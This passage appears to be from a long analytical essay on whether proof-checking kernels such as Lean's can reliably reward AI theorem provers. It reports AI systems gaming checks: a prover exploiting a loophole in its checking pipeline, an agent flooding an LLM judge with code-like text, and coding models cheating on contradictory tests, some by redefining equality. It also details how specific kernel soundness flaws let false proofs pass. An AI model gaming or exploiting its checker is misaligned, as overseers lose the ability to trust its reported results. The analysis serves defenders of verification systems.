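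So a program resists search pressure if it exactly checks the property people want. The kernel checks whether a statement is derivable. If the statement is too weak, the prover can satisfy the check without doing the intended work, as Arunkumar and colleagues' model did.

Random verifier errors are less harmful to training than repeatable ones. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, model a verifier that accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones at fixed random rates, and they correct the training signal for those rates. If a verifier accepts any given wrong answer a tenth of the time, no wrong answer can average more than a tenth of the full reward in the long run. A deterministic checker with a flaw may have a far lower average error rate, but it gives full reward to the same exploit every time, so training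 can reinforce that exploit in a way the average doesn't reveal.

During training, such a flaw can cause a jump in the pass rate. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports that when the Chinese company Meituan trained a Lean prover, the pass rate surged near step 80 because the model had found a loophole in the checking pipeline. Learned judges can also fail abruptly. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to fill its answers with text resembling increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the language model judging them and made it approve failures.

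A sudden jump in the pass rate is visible, but if an exploit spreads slowly, or appears only on problems the prover would have solved anyway, the pass rate looks like ordinary progress. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can reliably detect accepted errors from a training record whose only information about correctness is the verifier's own verdicts, so logging more verdicts doesn't help.

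This limit is much less severe for formal proofs. Moya and colleagues assume that the record does not settle whether an accepted answer is correct. That assumption suits a question such as whether an essay is helpful, which takes a fresh human judgement to check. A saved Lean proof, however, contains everything needed to determine whether it is valid under the rules of the logic. A developer can run it through another checker or audit its axioms, and each provides the outside evidence that is missing according to the theorem.

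### Retraining a reward model and patching a checker

Developers usually repair a learned reward by collecting fresh judgements on the answers the search now produces and training a new reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of doing this k times during one reinforcement learning run. If the constants stay the same in each round and the distances add up, true reward becomes

$$R=d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k),$$

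so retraining adds $b\,d\log k$. With b = 0.2, ten rounds of retraining at d = 20 add about 9.2 to a true reward of 8. Gao and colleagues say the formula must fail beyond some number of rounds. It also leaves untouched the part of the error that comes from noise. Each new reward model is another approximation with its own mistakes, and the limit that Aouad and colleagues found suggests that further data buys less and less.

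A more targeted repair is to add another check. The *Gaia2* developers added one for the style of an answer, and it stopped the exploit they had seen. Lean's developers similarly gave Comparator a list of permitted axioms. A correct patch to a kernel removes the flaw entirely without making any other proof less likely to pass, whereas a new reward model changes the scores of all answers at once.

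After a patch to the checker, anyone who kept the old proofs can quickly check them all again. Lean's *Checker "kiota"* reports that a kernel written from scratch in Rust rechecks all of Mathlib in about 37 minutes. Proofs that relied on the flaw fail, and the others still pass. Rescoring old answers with a new reward model is just as easy, but a changed score doesn't show which model was wrong.

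Even when someone reports a flaw, patching the checker does not fix the model, which may have spent thousands of updates learning the exploit. Meituan's developers corrected their reward and then resumed training from step 80, before the surge could shape the rest of the run. If they had continued from the later model, the new reward would have had to train the exploit out of it. A model that has learned to look for loopholes in general may also keep doing so after the patch.

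### When a flaw is cheaper than a proof

How much pressure a flaw receives depends on what else would earn approval. Let v be the chance that an attempt is a valid proof. If the search stops at its first approval, that approval is false with probability

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+v}.$$

| Target | Chance of a valid proof per attempt | False share, ε = 10⁻⁹ | False share after hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
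| Routine lemma | 1 in 2 | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 50 billion |
| Hard competition problem | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Open problem | 1 in a billion | 50% | 1% |
| False statement | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Every row uses the same checker. For a routine lemma, the checker's flaw hardly matters, because the search almost always finds a proof before it finds the flaw. If the axioms are consistent, the checker can approve a false statement only because of a flaw. Hardening can make such approvals rarer, but it doesn't make the remaining ones more trustworthy.

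The costs are even more lopsided for a flaw that yields a proof of `False`, because the search pays for it once and can use it on every statement. Suppose that a valid proof costs c on average, a developer has m targets, and finding the flaw costs f. Exploiting the flaw is cheaper whenever

$$f<m\,c.$$

If honest proofs of 10,000 targets cost $100 each, exploiting a flaw is cheaper whenever finding it costs less than $1 million. No developer would deliberately choose the exploit, but training that rewards only the checker's approval doesn't distinguish it from honest proofs. The saving lasts until somebody notices the flaw and patches it.

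The nearest experimental evidence comes from programming. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in coding tasks to contradict the written instructions and told models to follow the instructions, so any pass meant that a model had cheated. GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time on a set of large software tasks with a single altered test value, and 54% of the time on another set where two tests contradicted each other. Some models redefined the equality operator so that every comparison succeeded, which closely resembles a Lean submission that changes the meaning of a symbol.

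These models are now old, and they could often edit the tests, which is far easier than finding a kernel bug. GPT-5 also cheated on only 2.9% of the smaller programming problems with an altered value. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often provers would cheat, but failure probably makes provers more likely to cheat too. Letting models resubmit after failed attempts raised the average cheating rate on the contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%. When Zhong and colleagues let the models stop and report that a task was faulty, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9%, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

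A prover's training set is likely to contain impossible tasks by accident. The audit of Lean benchmarks found dozens of statements with machine-checked counterexamples, and a prover can earn reward on those only by exploiting a flaw in the checker. Developers can give the prover an honest way to earn reward by also accepting a proof of the statement's negation. They can also remove statements that a quick search refutes. Neither measure helps with a statement that nobody can prove or refute.

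For open problems, the chance of an honest proof is low and the reward for claiming one is large. Rute (2025) warned people announcing AI proofs of unsolved problems that a system might exploit anything from inconsistent variables placed before the theorem to a true soundness bug. In December 2025, he thought such cases had been rare.

In September 2026, two formal-methods specialists, Max and Thomas, made a $256 bet in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*. Max wins if, within a year, somebody publishes a flawed AI-generated proof that passes Comparator and takes at least 48 hours to expose despite attention from two experienced Lean programmers. Both expect AI systems to find more soundness bugs and use them to cheat. Max adds that some of the bugs OpenAI has reported to Lean's developers may have turned up during reward hacking rather than a deliberate search, though he offers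 no evidence either way.

Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms, expects exploits to be too brittle to survive inspection. An exported proof is a plain list of declarations that can't run code, so experts can safely examine it in many ways. When someone writes the malformed declaration behind the false Collatz disproof back out as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before the declaration reaches the kernel. His argument is persuasive for a famous conjecture, because people will examine the proof closely. But nobody looks that closely at one accepted proof among the millions in a training run, so an exploit there only has to get past the automatic checks.

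## Whether kernel flaws run out: the record of AI searches for false proofs

In March 2026 the computer scientist Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released the month before, to search for proofs of `False` in several proof checkers. In about 72 hours of compute, it found seven in Rocq, two in nanoda and one in lean4lean, a kernel for Lean written in Lean. It found none in Lean's official kernel.

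This seemed to reflect well on the official kernel and to support de Moura's argument, made the same month, that a kernel has only finitely many bugs and that attacks use them up. But the comparison was uneven, because experts gave the model more precise tips about Rocq than about Lean. A good tip can narrow the search from a whole kernel to a few functions, so the counts of seven and zero reflect the tips as well as the kernels. Rocq could also be expected to have more flaws, because its kernel supports many features, and interactions among them had caused occasional soundness bugs for years. Lean's designers chose simpler foundations partly to avoid this. Nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, in its entire release history.

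Later discoveries show that the kernel had flaws when Stérin's experiment found none. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* preserves a proof of `False` that the official kernel accepted in versions 4.28.0, 4.29.1 and 4.33.0. Version 4.28.0 came out on 17 February, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.28.0* (2026), so this flaw predated the experiment and remained until August. The flaw behind July's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture was also already present, since VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists every version before 4.32.2 as affected.

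Suppose that the kernel had contained only two flaws and that the search had an independent chance p of finding each. It would have found neither with probability

$$(1-p)^2,$$

which is 25% even when p is one half. A single empty search is therefore weak evidence about a kernel, even when the searcher is good.

### Eight soundness flaws in a month

Between 22 July and 21 August 2026, Lean's developers released fixes for eight soundness flaws. The table lists an arithmetic bug from 2022, then these eight. The Comparator column applies to Comparator's standard settings, which recheck a proof with only the official kernel.

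| Fixed in | Found by | Where the flaw lay | Passed Comparator? | Accepted by nanoda? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | — | Arithmetic | Comparator did not exist | — |
| 4.32.1 (22 July 2026) | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Leftover variables in opaque definitions | No | — |
| 4.32.2 (28 July) | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | Nested data types | Yes | Only by an outdated version, through a separate flaw |
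| 4.33.0 (10 August) | — | Module system | No | — |
| 4.33.0 (10 August) | — | Recognising a proposition from its universe level | Yes | No |
| 4.33.0 (10 August) | — | Clashing internal names for nested types | No | — |
| 4.33.1 (21 August) | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Stored results of equality tests | Yes | No |
| 4.33.1 (21 August) | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Test for whether something is a proposition | Yes | Yes |
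| 4.33.1 (21 August) | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Reference counting in the runtime | — | No |

Hulin's flaw is typical of the less serious entries. While Lean builds a proof, it uses temporary variables that mean nothing once the proof is finished. The kernel checked that none remained in ordinary definitions or theorems, but not in opaque definitions, whose contents later proofs can't unfold. A metaprogram could exploit this only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. According to Lean's release notes, such a program already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted, and Comparator was safe.

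The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) classifies each kernel fix in that release by whether it corrects a soundness bug and whether the problem threatened Comparator's users. It lists the two July fixes again, along with three more soundness flaws, a "possible soundness issue" that the table omits, and six changes that fix no known soundness bug. It does not name who found the new flaws. The developers probably found at least some of them while reviewing the kernel after the Collatz affair, since several are close to the code that had failed.

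The two "yes" entries under Comparator for release 4.33.1 are inferred from the fact that the false proofs survive export to text and Comparator's last step passes exported text to the official kernel. If this inference is correct, four of the eight flaws could have let a false theorem through Comparator, and the current version of nanoda would have stopped three of those four.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

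The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure on positive whole numbers. If the number is even, halve it; if it is odd, multiply it by 3 and add 1; then repeat. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and mathematicians have failed to prove or refute it for nearly a century.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and its axiom list was empty. The official kernel and a roughly week-old copy of nanoda both accepted it.

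The flaw in the official kernel concerned nested data types. In a tree whose nodes each hold a list of smaller trees, for example, the type "tree" appears inside the type "list of trees". The kernel handles such a type by generating a simpler auxiliary type, in which the list is specialised to trees, and checking that instead. Some types also take a phantom parameter, which they name but their contents never use. The auxiliary type left out this parameter and the expression supplied for it, so the kernel never checked that expression, and a submission could supply one that broke the rules of the logic.

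Ordinary source code couldn't trigger this bug, because Lean's elaborator checks the missing argument and reports the error. A metaprogram could, by bypassing the elaborator and sending the declaration straight to the kernel. People were therefore less likely to hit the bug by accident, but it was still a kernel flaw, because the kernel is supposed to be safe without the elaborator.

Nanoda did check the phantom argument, but it had a flaw in how it handled projections, the terms that read one field out of a structure, such as the first half of a pair. It didn't verify that the type named in a projection was the type of the structure being read. Kumar's file put a bad projection in the place that the official kernel skipped, so only nanoda checked it, and nanoda wrongly approved it.

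According to the postmortem that skybrian excerpted, Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug separately, and nanoda had a fix a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggested that the reports came close together because models strong enough to find this kind of bug had recently become available.

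Kiran Gopinathan, who had tested lean-zip in April, traced the problem on 28 July. He cut the disproof down to a small proof of `False` and reported it. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later and released it in 4.32.2 the same day. In the release notes, they credit Kumar with the discovery and Gopinathan with the report, warn that the bug could be exploited through Comparator, and urge anyone who checks hostile proofs to update nanoda.

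In the security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) showed on 2 August that the flaw also let Lean prove 0 = 1 with no axioms, even under the strictest kernel checking, and that replaying the compiled file through Lean's own checker didn't catch the false proof. Brossard also wrote that no stable release contained the fix, although version 4.32.2, which did, had been out for five days.

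Even with a conclusion this famous, three days passed between the file's publication and the report that explained it.

### The flaws that OpenAI's models found

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find the last three flaws in the table. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes the repairs, which affect three quite different parts of the program.

The kernel often has to check whether two expressions are equal by definition. A positive result is correct, but the test sometimes misses a real equality, because a complete test could run for far too long. The kernel can therefore confirm that A equals B and that B equals C but fail to confirm that A equals C.

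To save time, the kernel stored equality results in groups. After confirming that A equalled B and B equalled C, it put all three in one group and then accepted that A equalled C. This was logically correct, but the kernel had rejected the same equality before the other two checks, so its result depended on which checks it had already run. A carefully built submission used this inconsistency to make the kernel generate a recursion rule that didn't match its own declared type, and derived `False` from the mismatch. The kernel now stores the result for each pair separately.

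This kind of flaw is hard for an auditor to catch. The equality test was sound, and grouping equal things together is a standard technique. Combining them was wrong only because another part of the kernel relied on the test giving the same answer every time it was run.

Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so it must recognise propositions and stop anyone from reading data out of their proofs. Otherwise someone could store "true" in one proof and "false" in another proof of the same proposition, then conclude that true equals false.

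Before allowing a piece of data to be read, the kernel tests whether the source is a proposition by simplifying an expression. If the simplification got stuck, the kernel treated the source as not a proposition and allowed the reading, when it should have rejected the submission. Defenders of small kernels point out that kernel authors are free to refuse any case they can't settle.

Nanoda accepted the resulting false proof too. The developers believe lean4lean doesn't have this bug. They had to make the repair twice, because another file of the official kernel contained its own copy of the old test, under a comment saying that it should use the shared one.

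The remaining flaw was in how the runtime, the support code under every compiled Lean program, counts references. The runtime tracks how many places are using each object in memory and frees the object when the count reaches zero. The counter has 32 bits, so an input that creates enough references can make it overflow and wrap around. The runtime may then free an object that the kernel is still using, and new data can overwrite it. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could use this to get a proof of `False` accepted. The repair stops the runtime from ever freeing an object whose counter overflows. Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime were not affected.

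Reading the kernel's rules would not have revealed this flaw, because every rule was correct. The flaw also weakens the claim that a kernel gives the same result on every machine, since an attack that worked on a machine with more memory could not have finished on one with 8 gigabytes.

According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), only a deliberately constructed input can trigger any of the three flaws. They matter to someone who checks proofs from an untrusted source, but pose little risk to a team that elaborates only its own code. AI-generated proofs are untrusted unless somebody reviews them, so this is more reassuring for working mathematicians than for AI developers.

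### Why the number of flaws can't settle the matter

If a kernel has a finite number of flaws, the summer's discoveries reduced the number left, and later searches should find fewer. A more pessimistic possibility is that each stronger model finds flaws its predecessors could not, so the discoveries will continue as long as models improve. Finding eight flaws in a month is consistent with either possibility.

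The number of flaws a search finds does not determine how many remain. Suppose that kernel A has 10 flaws and a search finds each with a probability of 80%, while kernel B has 80 flaws and the search finds each with a probability of 10%. The search finds eight flaws on average in each kernel, so repairing them leaves an average of two in kernel A and 72 in kernel B.

Repeating the same amount of search would distinguish the two kernels, because on average it would find 1.6 flaws in kernel A and 7.2 in kernel B. It is therefore useful to measure the number of new flaws per unit of search, with the model, compute and hints held fixed. If that number falls from one round to the next, the search is running out of flaws it can find.

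Researchers could test whether stronger models find deeper flaws by running an old and a new model on the same version of the kernel. Lean 4.28.0 would suit this well because it is now known to contain several flaws. Giving a newer model 72 hours and Stérin's original hints would show how much better models contributed to the summer's discoveries. The newer model's training data would have to exclude the later patches, since they reveal the flaws.

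Lean's release notes name several of those who found flaws, and sometimes the models they used, but don't give the compute spent or how many searches found nothing. The budget for Stérin's experiment is known, but the budget for the OpenAI work isn't. The difference between zero flaws in March and three in August might reflect a better model, a hundred times the compute, or a good guess about where to look after the Collatz case.

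The overlap between separate searches gives another estimate. If one search finds $n_1$ flaws, a second finds $n_2$, and $m$ of them are the same, the total is roughly

$$N\approx\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

The formula ecologists use to estimate fish populations can also estimate the number of kernel flaws. If one search finds six flaws and another finds five, with three in common, the estimate is about ten. But two similar models are likely to overlook the same flaws, so the estimate will usually be too low.

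The nanoda bug might be one such overlap, because Kumar's model may have found it independently of Chen. That would be mildly hopeful, since two searches would be unlikely to find the same flaw if nanoda had hundreds that were equally easy to find. But if the model had read Chen's report, the overlap is not evidence of how many flaws nanoda has. Kumar can't tell which happened, so this overlap is of little use, even though it is the best example in the record.

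### What counts as one flaw

Even the total of eight depends on what is counted and how. An OpenAI agent produced two distinct exploits from the equality flaw, so a list of false proofs would be longer than a list of bugs. The Arena's preserved proof, by contrast, needs both the equality flaw and the faulty test for propositions, so repairing either one blocks it. Tallying fixes by release would count the three Selsam flaws twice, because the September notes for 4.34.0 present them as highlights although 4.33.1 had already fixed them in August.

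People also disagree about where the kernel ends. Trail of Bits says the string-slicing flaw it found lay outside the kernel, and the 4.34.0 notes list the fix among performance and robustness changes. The flaw would be included in a count of ways to make Lean display a false theorem as proved, but not in a count of kernel bugs.

January's malformed number is harder to classify as a soundness bug. When Hanson posted his false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he wrote that he didn't know whether it was one, because he had deliberately sent the kernel a badly formed declaration. Hulin's flaw in July also needed a hostile metaprogram inside Lean, and the developers called it a soundness bug. If January's case counts too, the official kernel had already accepted a false proof two months before Stérin's experiment found nothing.

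Lean also uses GMP, an outside library, for arithmetic on very large numbers. GMP versions before 6.3.0 contain errors that can make Lean produce unsound results in rare cases, and Lean's portable Linux releases used version 6.1.2 until August 2026. The developers moved to GMP 6.3.0 in Lean 4.33.1, but they don't include GMP among that month's three routes to `False`.

### Signs of a rising yield, and signs of a shrinking stock

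The best evidence for a rising yield is the age of the flaws. The Collatz bug was in every Lean 4 version before the fix, and the official kernel accepted the Arena's false proof from at least February, so both flaws predate June. People had years to find the Collatz bug, and Opus 4.6 tried in March, but the discoveries clustered once GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's internal models were searching. This fits Breitner's suggestion.

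Public fixes could have produced a similar cluster, because each one shows other searchers what sort of mistake the kernel's developers make. For instance, the release of 10 August fixed one way the kernel could fail to recognise a proposition, and the release of 21 August fixed another. A person or a model that had studied the earlier patch would have had reason to look for similar failures. The evidence therefore supports the claim that searches became more productive, but not that better models were the only reason.

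The repairs also went beyond the reported bugs, which supports the view that attacks make kernels more reliable. The kernel used to add the recursion rules it generates for a new data type without checking them. It now confirms that each rule produces a result of the declared type. This check would have stopped the attack on the equality flaw even if nobody had discovered the flaw, and it may stop similar attacks. The kernel also rejects numbers larger than 128 megabytes by default, which keeps hostile inputs away from rarely used parts of the arithmetic code.

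Past attacks have also become permanent tests. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* lists 49 invalid proofs in the test suite in June 2026. By late November there were 97, and the Arena shows the official kernel, then at version 4.35.0, rejecting all of them. The tests are good protection against old mistakes coming back, but not against new ones.

Neither body of evidence includes the number that would decide the question. For now, it's reasonable to believe that stronger search found old flaws faster, and that getting a false proof past the official kernel of late 2026 is harder than getting one past the kernel Stérin attacked, though how much harder is unknown.

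### Why a changing kernel never quite runs out

De Moura's argument from finitely many bugs works for fixed code, but the official kernel keeps changing. The 4.33.0 release notes list twelve kernel fixes and hardening changes, and the August and September releases replaced the store of equality results, added the check on recursion rules and limited the size of numbers. Most of these changes were meant to make the kernel safer, but each also introduced new code that could contain a mistake.

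A small model shows the effect. Suppose that each release adds b new flaws on average, and that between releases people find and repair a fraction p of those present. The number of flaws N then changes according to

$$N_{\text{next}}=(1-p)\,N+b,$$

and it settles at b/p. If b is one half and p is a quarter, the kernel has two flaws on average. If better models raise p to one half, the number falls to one. It reaches zero only if the developers stop introducing flaws.

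In the settled state, the number of flaws found per release is p times b/p, which equals b. People therefore find half a flaw per release on average, whether the search is weak or strong. When the search suddenly improves, it finds half of the two flaws that have accumulated, so the yield rises from half a flaw to one. It then falls back towards b.

This model predicts a burst like the summer's when a much stronger search is applied to an old stock of flaws. A rising yield can therefore be followed by a shrinking stock. But the model is too optimistic because it treats every flaw as equally easy to find. Hard flaws will remain after the easy ones are gone, and the next jump in AI strength may produce another burst.

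Lean's history also shows how new features add flaws to the kernel. In December 2021 Mario Carneiro, who had written his thesis on Lean's logic, called nested data types in the kernel the biggest new thing in Lean 4. In Lean 3, code outside the kernel had translated them into simpler types, and the kernel checked the result. Moving them into the kernel made them easier for tactics to use, but it also put the Collatz flaw and the clash of internal names in the one program that everyone has to trust. After the Collatz affair, the blog Machine Logic ran a post titled *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a fair question to ask about nested data types.

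Making a checker faster also adds code. The kernel kept groups of equal expressions only to avoid repeating work, and it uses GMP for speed too. Demand for faster checking will probably grow as AI developers check more proofs. The fastest checker in the Arena, nano-lean, checks Mathlib in 63 seconds of processor time, compared with about 34 minutes for the official kernel. But new checkers have their own bugs. Nine of the 36 checkers listed in late November accept at least one invalid proof from the public suite, including some proofs that the official kernel began rejecting months earlier.

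A kernel could come close to running out of flaws if its developers froze it, removed features that few people need, and let strong models attack the same code for years. Users would have to give up new features and some speed. So far, Lean's developers have chosen to repair and extend the kernel instead.

### De Moura's claims after the summer

The claim that kernels are small enough to audit held up worst of those de Moura made for them in March. Anyone could read the code for nested types, but for years nobody noticed that it skipped an argument. AI systems proved useful for auditing, but attackers can use them as readily as defenders can. The reference-counting flaw also shows that auditing the kernel alone is not enough.

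The claim of determinism mostly held up. The same file still gets the same result on the same machine, which is why Gopinathan could reduce Kumar's file to a short test for the developers. But differences between machines were more common than the claim suggests. Until 4.33.0, the kernel stopped checking deeply nested expressions when it ran out of stack space, and the amount available varied with the platform and the build. A valid proof could therefore fail on one computer and pass on another. Unlike the memory flaw, this problem couldn't make a false proof pass.

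The developers' response supports the claim that attacks improve kernels. They fixed the Collatz bug within an hour, looked for related mistakes and added defensive checks. In Lean's July notes, they promised to invest further in testing and independent checkers. All of this depended on somebody reporting the flaws, which Selsam did even though he works for a company whose provers could have earned rewards by exploiting them.

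According to the postmortem, an independent kernel was still a good defence, because the Collatz proof had needed two unrelated bugs, one of which had already been fixed in nanoda. That reasoning was sound for the Collatz case, but within weeks the faulty test for propositions showed that a single kind of mistake could make both the official kernel and an up-to-date nanoda accept a false proof.

De Moura has become less optimistic in tone. Brossard quotes him as saying of the Collatz bug, "This is going to keep happening," and adding that AI systems are very good at exploiting kernel bugs. In March he was confident because he thought the number of bugs was finite. He could still be right about that, but by August he expected more false proofs and didn't say when they would stop.

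## Whether several kernels, or a kernel proved correct, close the gap

In March 2026 de Moura argued that an attacker facing several independent kernels would need to exploit the same bug in all of them. If he is right, a second kernel protects users from every flaw the two don't share, so how much it reduces the risk depends on how alike the kernels are. A more ambitious remedy is to prove mathematically that a kernel follows its own rules. This also reduces the risk, but nobody has finished such a proof for Lean.

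### Two kernels with different bugs

An attacker needs one file that every kernel accepts. If kernels A and B have different flaws, putting a separate false proof for each in the file doesn't work, because each kernel rejects the proof aimed at the other. But if A's flaw is a missing check, as many are, the attacker can take the part of a declaration that A never inspects and put an expression there that B wrongly approves. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture combined two unrelated bugs in this way. Lean's July release notes acknowledge that the official kernel's bug made such combinations possible.

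De Moura's claim is too strong, although not every pair of flaws combines. If one kernel checks everything but misjudges a few expressions, the attacker has to find an expression that both kernels misjudge. A skipped check is therefore the more dangerous kind of flaw when someone runs two kernels. Doubling the flaws in each kernel from two to four also raises the number of pairs an attacker can try from four to 16.

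### How much a second kernel helps

Suppose that each of two kernels wrongly accepts 1% of attacks. If their failures are independent, both accept the same attack with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. If instead a tenth of each kernel's failures are shared, 0.1% of attacks get past both for the same reason. The other 0.9% in each kernel are independent, so the joint rate is

$$0.001+0.009^2\approx 0.108\%,$$

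which is nearly eleven times higher. Among a thousand separate attacks, at least one gets past both kernels with a probability of about 10% in the first case and 66% in the second.

| Kernels that must all accept | Attacks that pass if failures are independent | Attacks that pass if all kernels share a tenth of their failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1001% |

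A third kernel cuts the risk a hundredfold if the kernels fail independently, but barely changes it if they share errors. When they share errors, adding a less similar kernel helps more than adding another of the same sort.

Programmers can make the same errors without copying from each other. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more random inputs and compared the programs' answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

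Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when only about 126 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One mistake was to compare the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision that the specification required.

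Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained the year before why separately written programs fail together, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on a particular input. Two programs written separately then both fail on a random input with probability

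$$E[\theta^2]=(E[\theta])^2+\operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term is the figure for independent failures, and the second is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Suppose that 2% of attacks on kernels depend on a subtle rule that half of all authors get wrong, and that all kernels reject the rest. Each kernel then accepts 1% of attacks on average, but two kernels whose authors never saw each other's code both accept 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.5%. That is fifty times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent. An attacker will do better still, because an attacker looks for hard inputs, while Knight and Leveson chose theirs at random.

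### Where kernels get the same errors

The plainest cause is ported code. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean derives directly from the official C++ kernel and is "not really an independent implementation". Lean4lean had the Collatz bug for this reason. The postmortem that skybrian excerpted explains that lean4lean's treatment of inductive types is a port of the official one. (Inductive types are data types defined by listing the ways to build their values, such as lists and trees.)

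Authors can also misread a rule in the same way, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts. This may explain why the official kernel and nanoda shared August's faulty test for propositions, or one author may have learned the approach from the other's code.

Different kernels can also share flaws in the software they depend on. Seven of the Arena's checkers are written in Lean, so they run on the same runtime as the official kernel. The Lean Language Reference describes only kernels built without that runtime as unaffected by August's reference-counting flaw. Two kernels that both use an old version of GMP for large numbers can get the same wrong answer from it.

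Shared tests are a less obvious source of mistakes common to several kernels. The Arena offers its test suite for download and recommends part of it as a starting point for people writing a new kernel. This is good advice because it stops them from repeating known mistakes, but people who develop against the same suite will tend to overlook the same cases that it leaves out.

A second kernel also gives no protection against errors it doesn't check for. *Type Checking in Lean 4* says that people writing a checker may leave out the code that checks inductive types if they care only about the core of the system. Such a checker can be useful for study, but several of the summer's flaws were in the part it omits.

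### What the Lean Kernel Arena measures

The Lean Kernel Arena grew from 7 kernels and 133 tests in March 2026 to 36 checkers and 277 tests in late November. Of the 277 tests, 97 are invalid proofs, 150 are valid ones, and 30 have no agreed answer. The checkers include some written in COBOL, Fortran, TeX and x86-64 assembly. The March and November figures can't be used to measure progress, because Lean Kernel Arena's *Rounds* says results are comparable only within a round, and the organisers haven't closed one yet.

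The 36 checkers provide far fewer than 36 independent checks. The official kernel appears twice, as a release and as a nightly build. Tenet appears in C#, Haskell and Java, and kefir, pestka and metalean each have two entries. An earlier entry, sonanoda, is a fork of nanoda that skips some comparisons between proofs to save time. Rewriting a checker in another language doesn't correct misunderstandings carried over from the earlier version, and it can introduce mistakes. For example, Tenet's Java version accepts an invalid proof about logarithms that the C# and Haskell versions reject.

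The mistakes also cluster. The nine checkers that accept invalid proofs do so 29 times in total, so if the errors fell at random, we would expect about 0.3 checkers to make a mistake on each test. But six accept the invalid proof in one test, which involves recursion rules for nested data types. Judging by their names, those six come from four projects, and they use five languages. The suite isn't a random sample of attacks, since contributors have good reason to submit proofs that some kernel wrongly accepted. Even so, the pattern looks much more like the correlated failures Knight and Leveson found than like independent errors.

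Disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone, as the slides for a June 2026 talk on Lean argue. But a disagreement doesn't show which kernel is wrong, or whether either is. For example, one of the 30 undecided tests concerns when two values of a type that holds no information count as equal. Nine checkers accept it, 26 reject it and one declines to answer. Version 4.35.0 of the official kernel rejects it, but the nightly build of 14 November accepts it. Lean has no complete written standard that settles such cases, so checker authors often have to treat the official kernel's behaviour as the rule.

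If a user requires several kernels to agree, one kernel's mistaken rejection is enough to block a valid proof. Lean4lean wrongly rejects seven of the 150 valid tests, including a 1.5-gigabyte development named after the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations. Some checkers decline tests that use features they lack. The Arena leaves declined tests out of its correctness scores, but a harness must not count a declined proof as accepted, because an attacker could then get past the second kernel by using a feature it doesn't support.

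Speed is less of an obstacle. Nanoda checks Mathlib in 16 minutes of processor time and the official kernel takes about 34, so running both takes about 50% more time than running the official kernel alone. Adding nano-lean, the fastest checker, takes about 3% more.

All these results concern exported proofs. When Rute asked in January what form of input the Arena would use, Joachim Breitner answered that it would stay in "a nice safe walled garden" and judge only text files. A perfect score therefore doesn't show whether the sandbox or the script that passes a proof to the checker is reliable.

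### A checker for the riskiest part

Lean-inductive-models is a newer checker that concentrates on inductive types. According to The Lean Language Reference, it and nanoda both caught the two exploits that an OpenAI agent built from August's equality flaw. The Arena's entry "ind-models" is probably the same program. That entry gives the right answer on all 247 tests that have one and takes 7% longer than the official kernel to check Mathlib.

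Its timings suggest that it runs the official kernel and then makes its own checks of the data types. On the Arena's longer computation tests, its times are mostly within a few percent of the official kernel's, while on whole libraries it takes up to 60% longer. If so, it adds protection where recent bugs have been most common, but it shares any error in the official kernel's core and should not count as a second kernel.

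### What it means to prove a kernel correct

*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) lists testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification as the main ways to keep mistakes out of a proof assistant. Carneiro thinks testing does little against soundness bugs, which tend to occur in cases the developer never considered. A second kernel helps if its author considered those cases, while a formal proof has to cover every case, including any that nobody thought of.

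To verify a kernel, somebody first writes the rules of its logic as a formal definition. They also need the kernel's code in a language about which they can prove theorems. They then prove that whatever the code accepts, the rules allow. For the function that works out an expression's type, the theorem has the form

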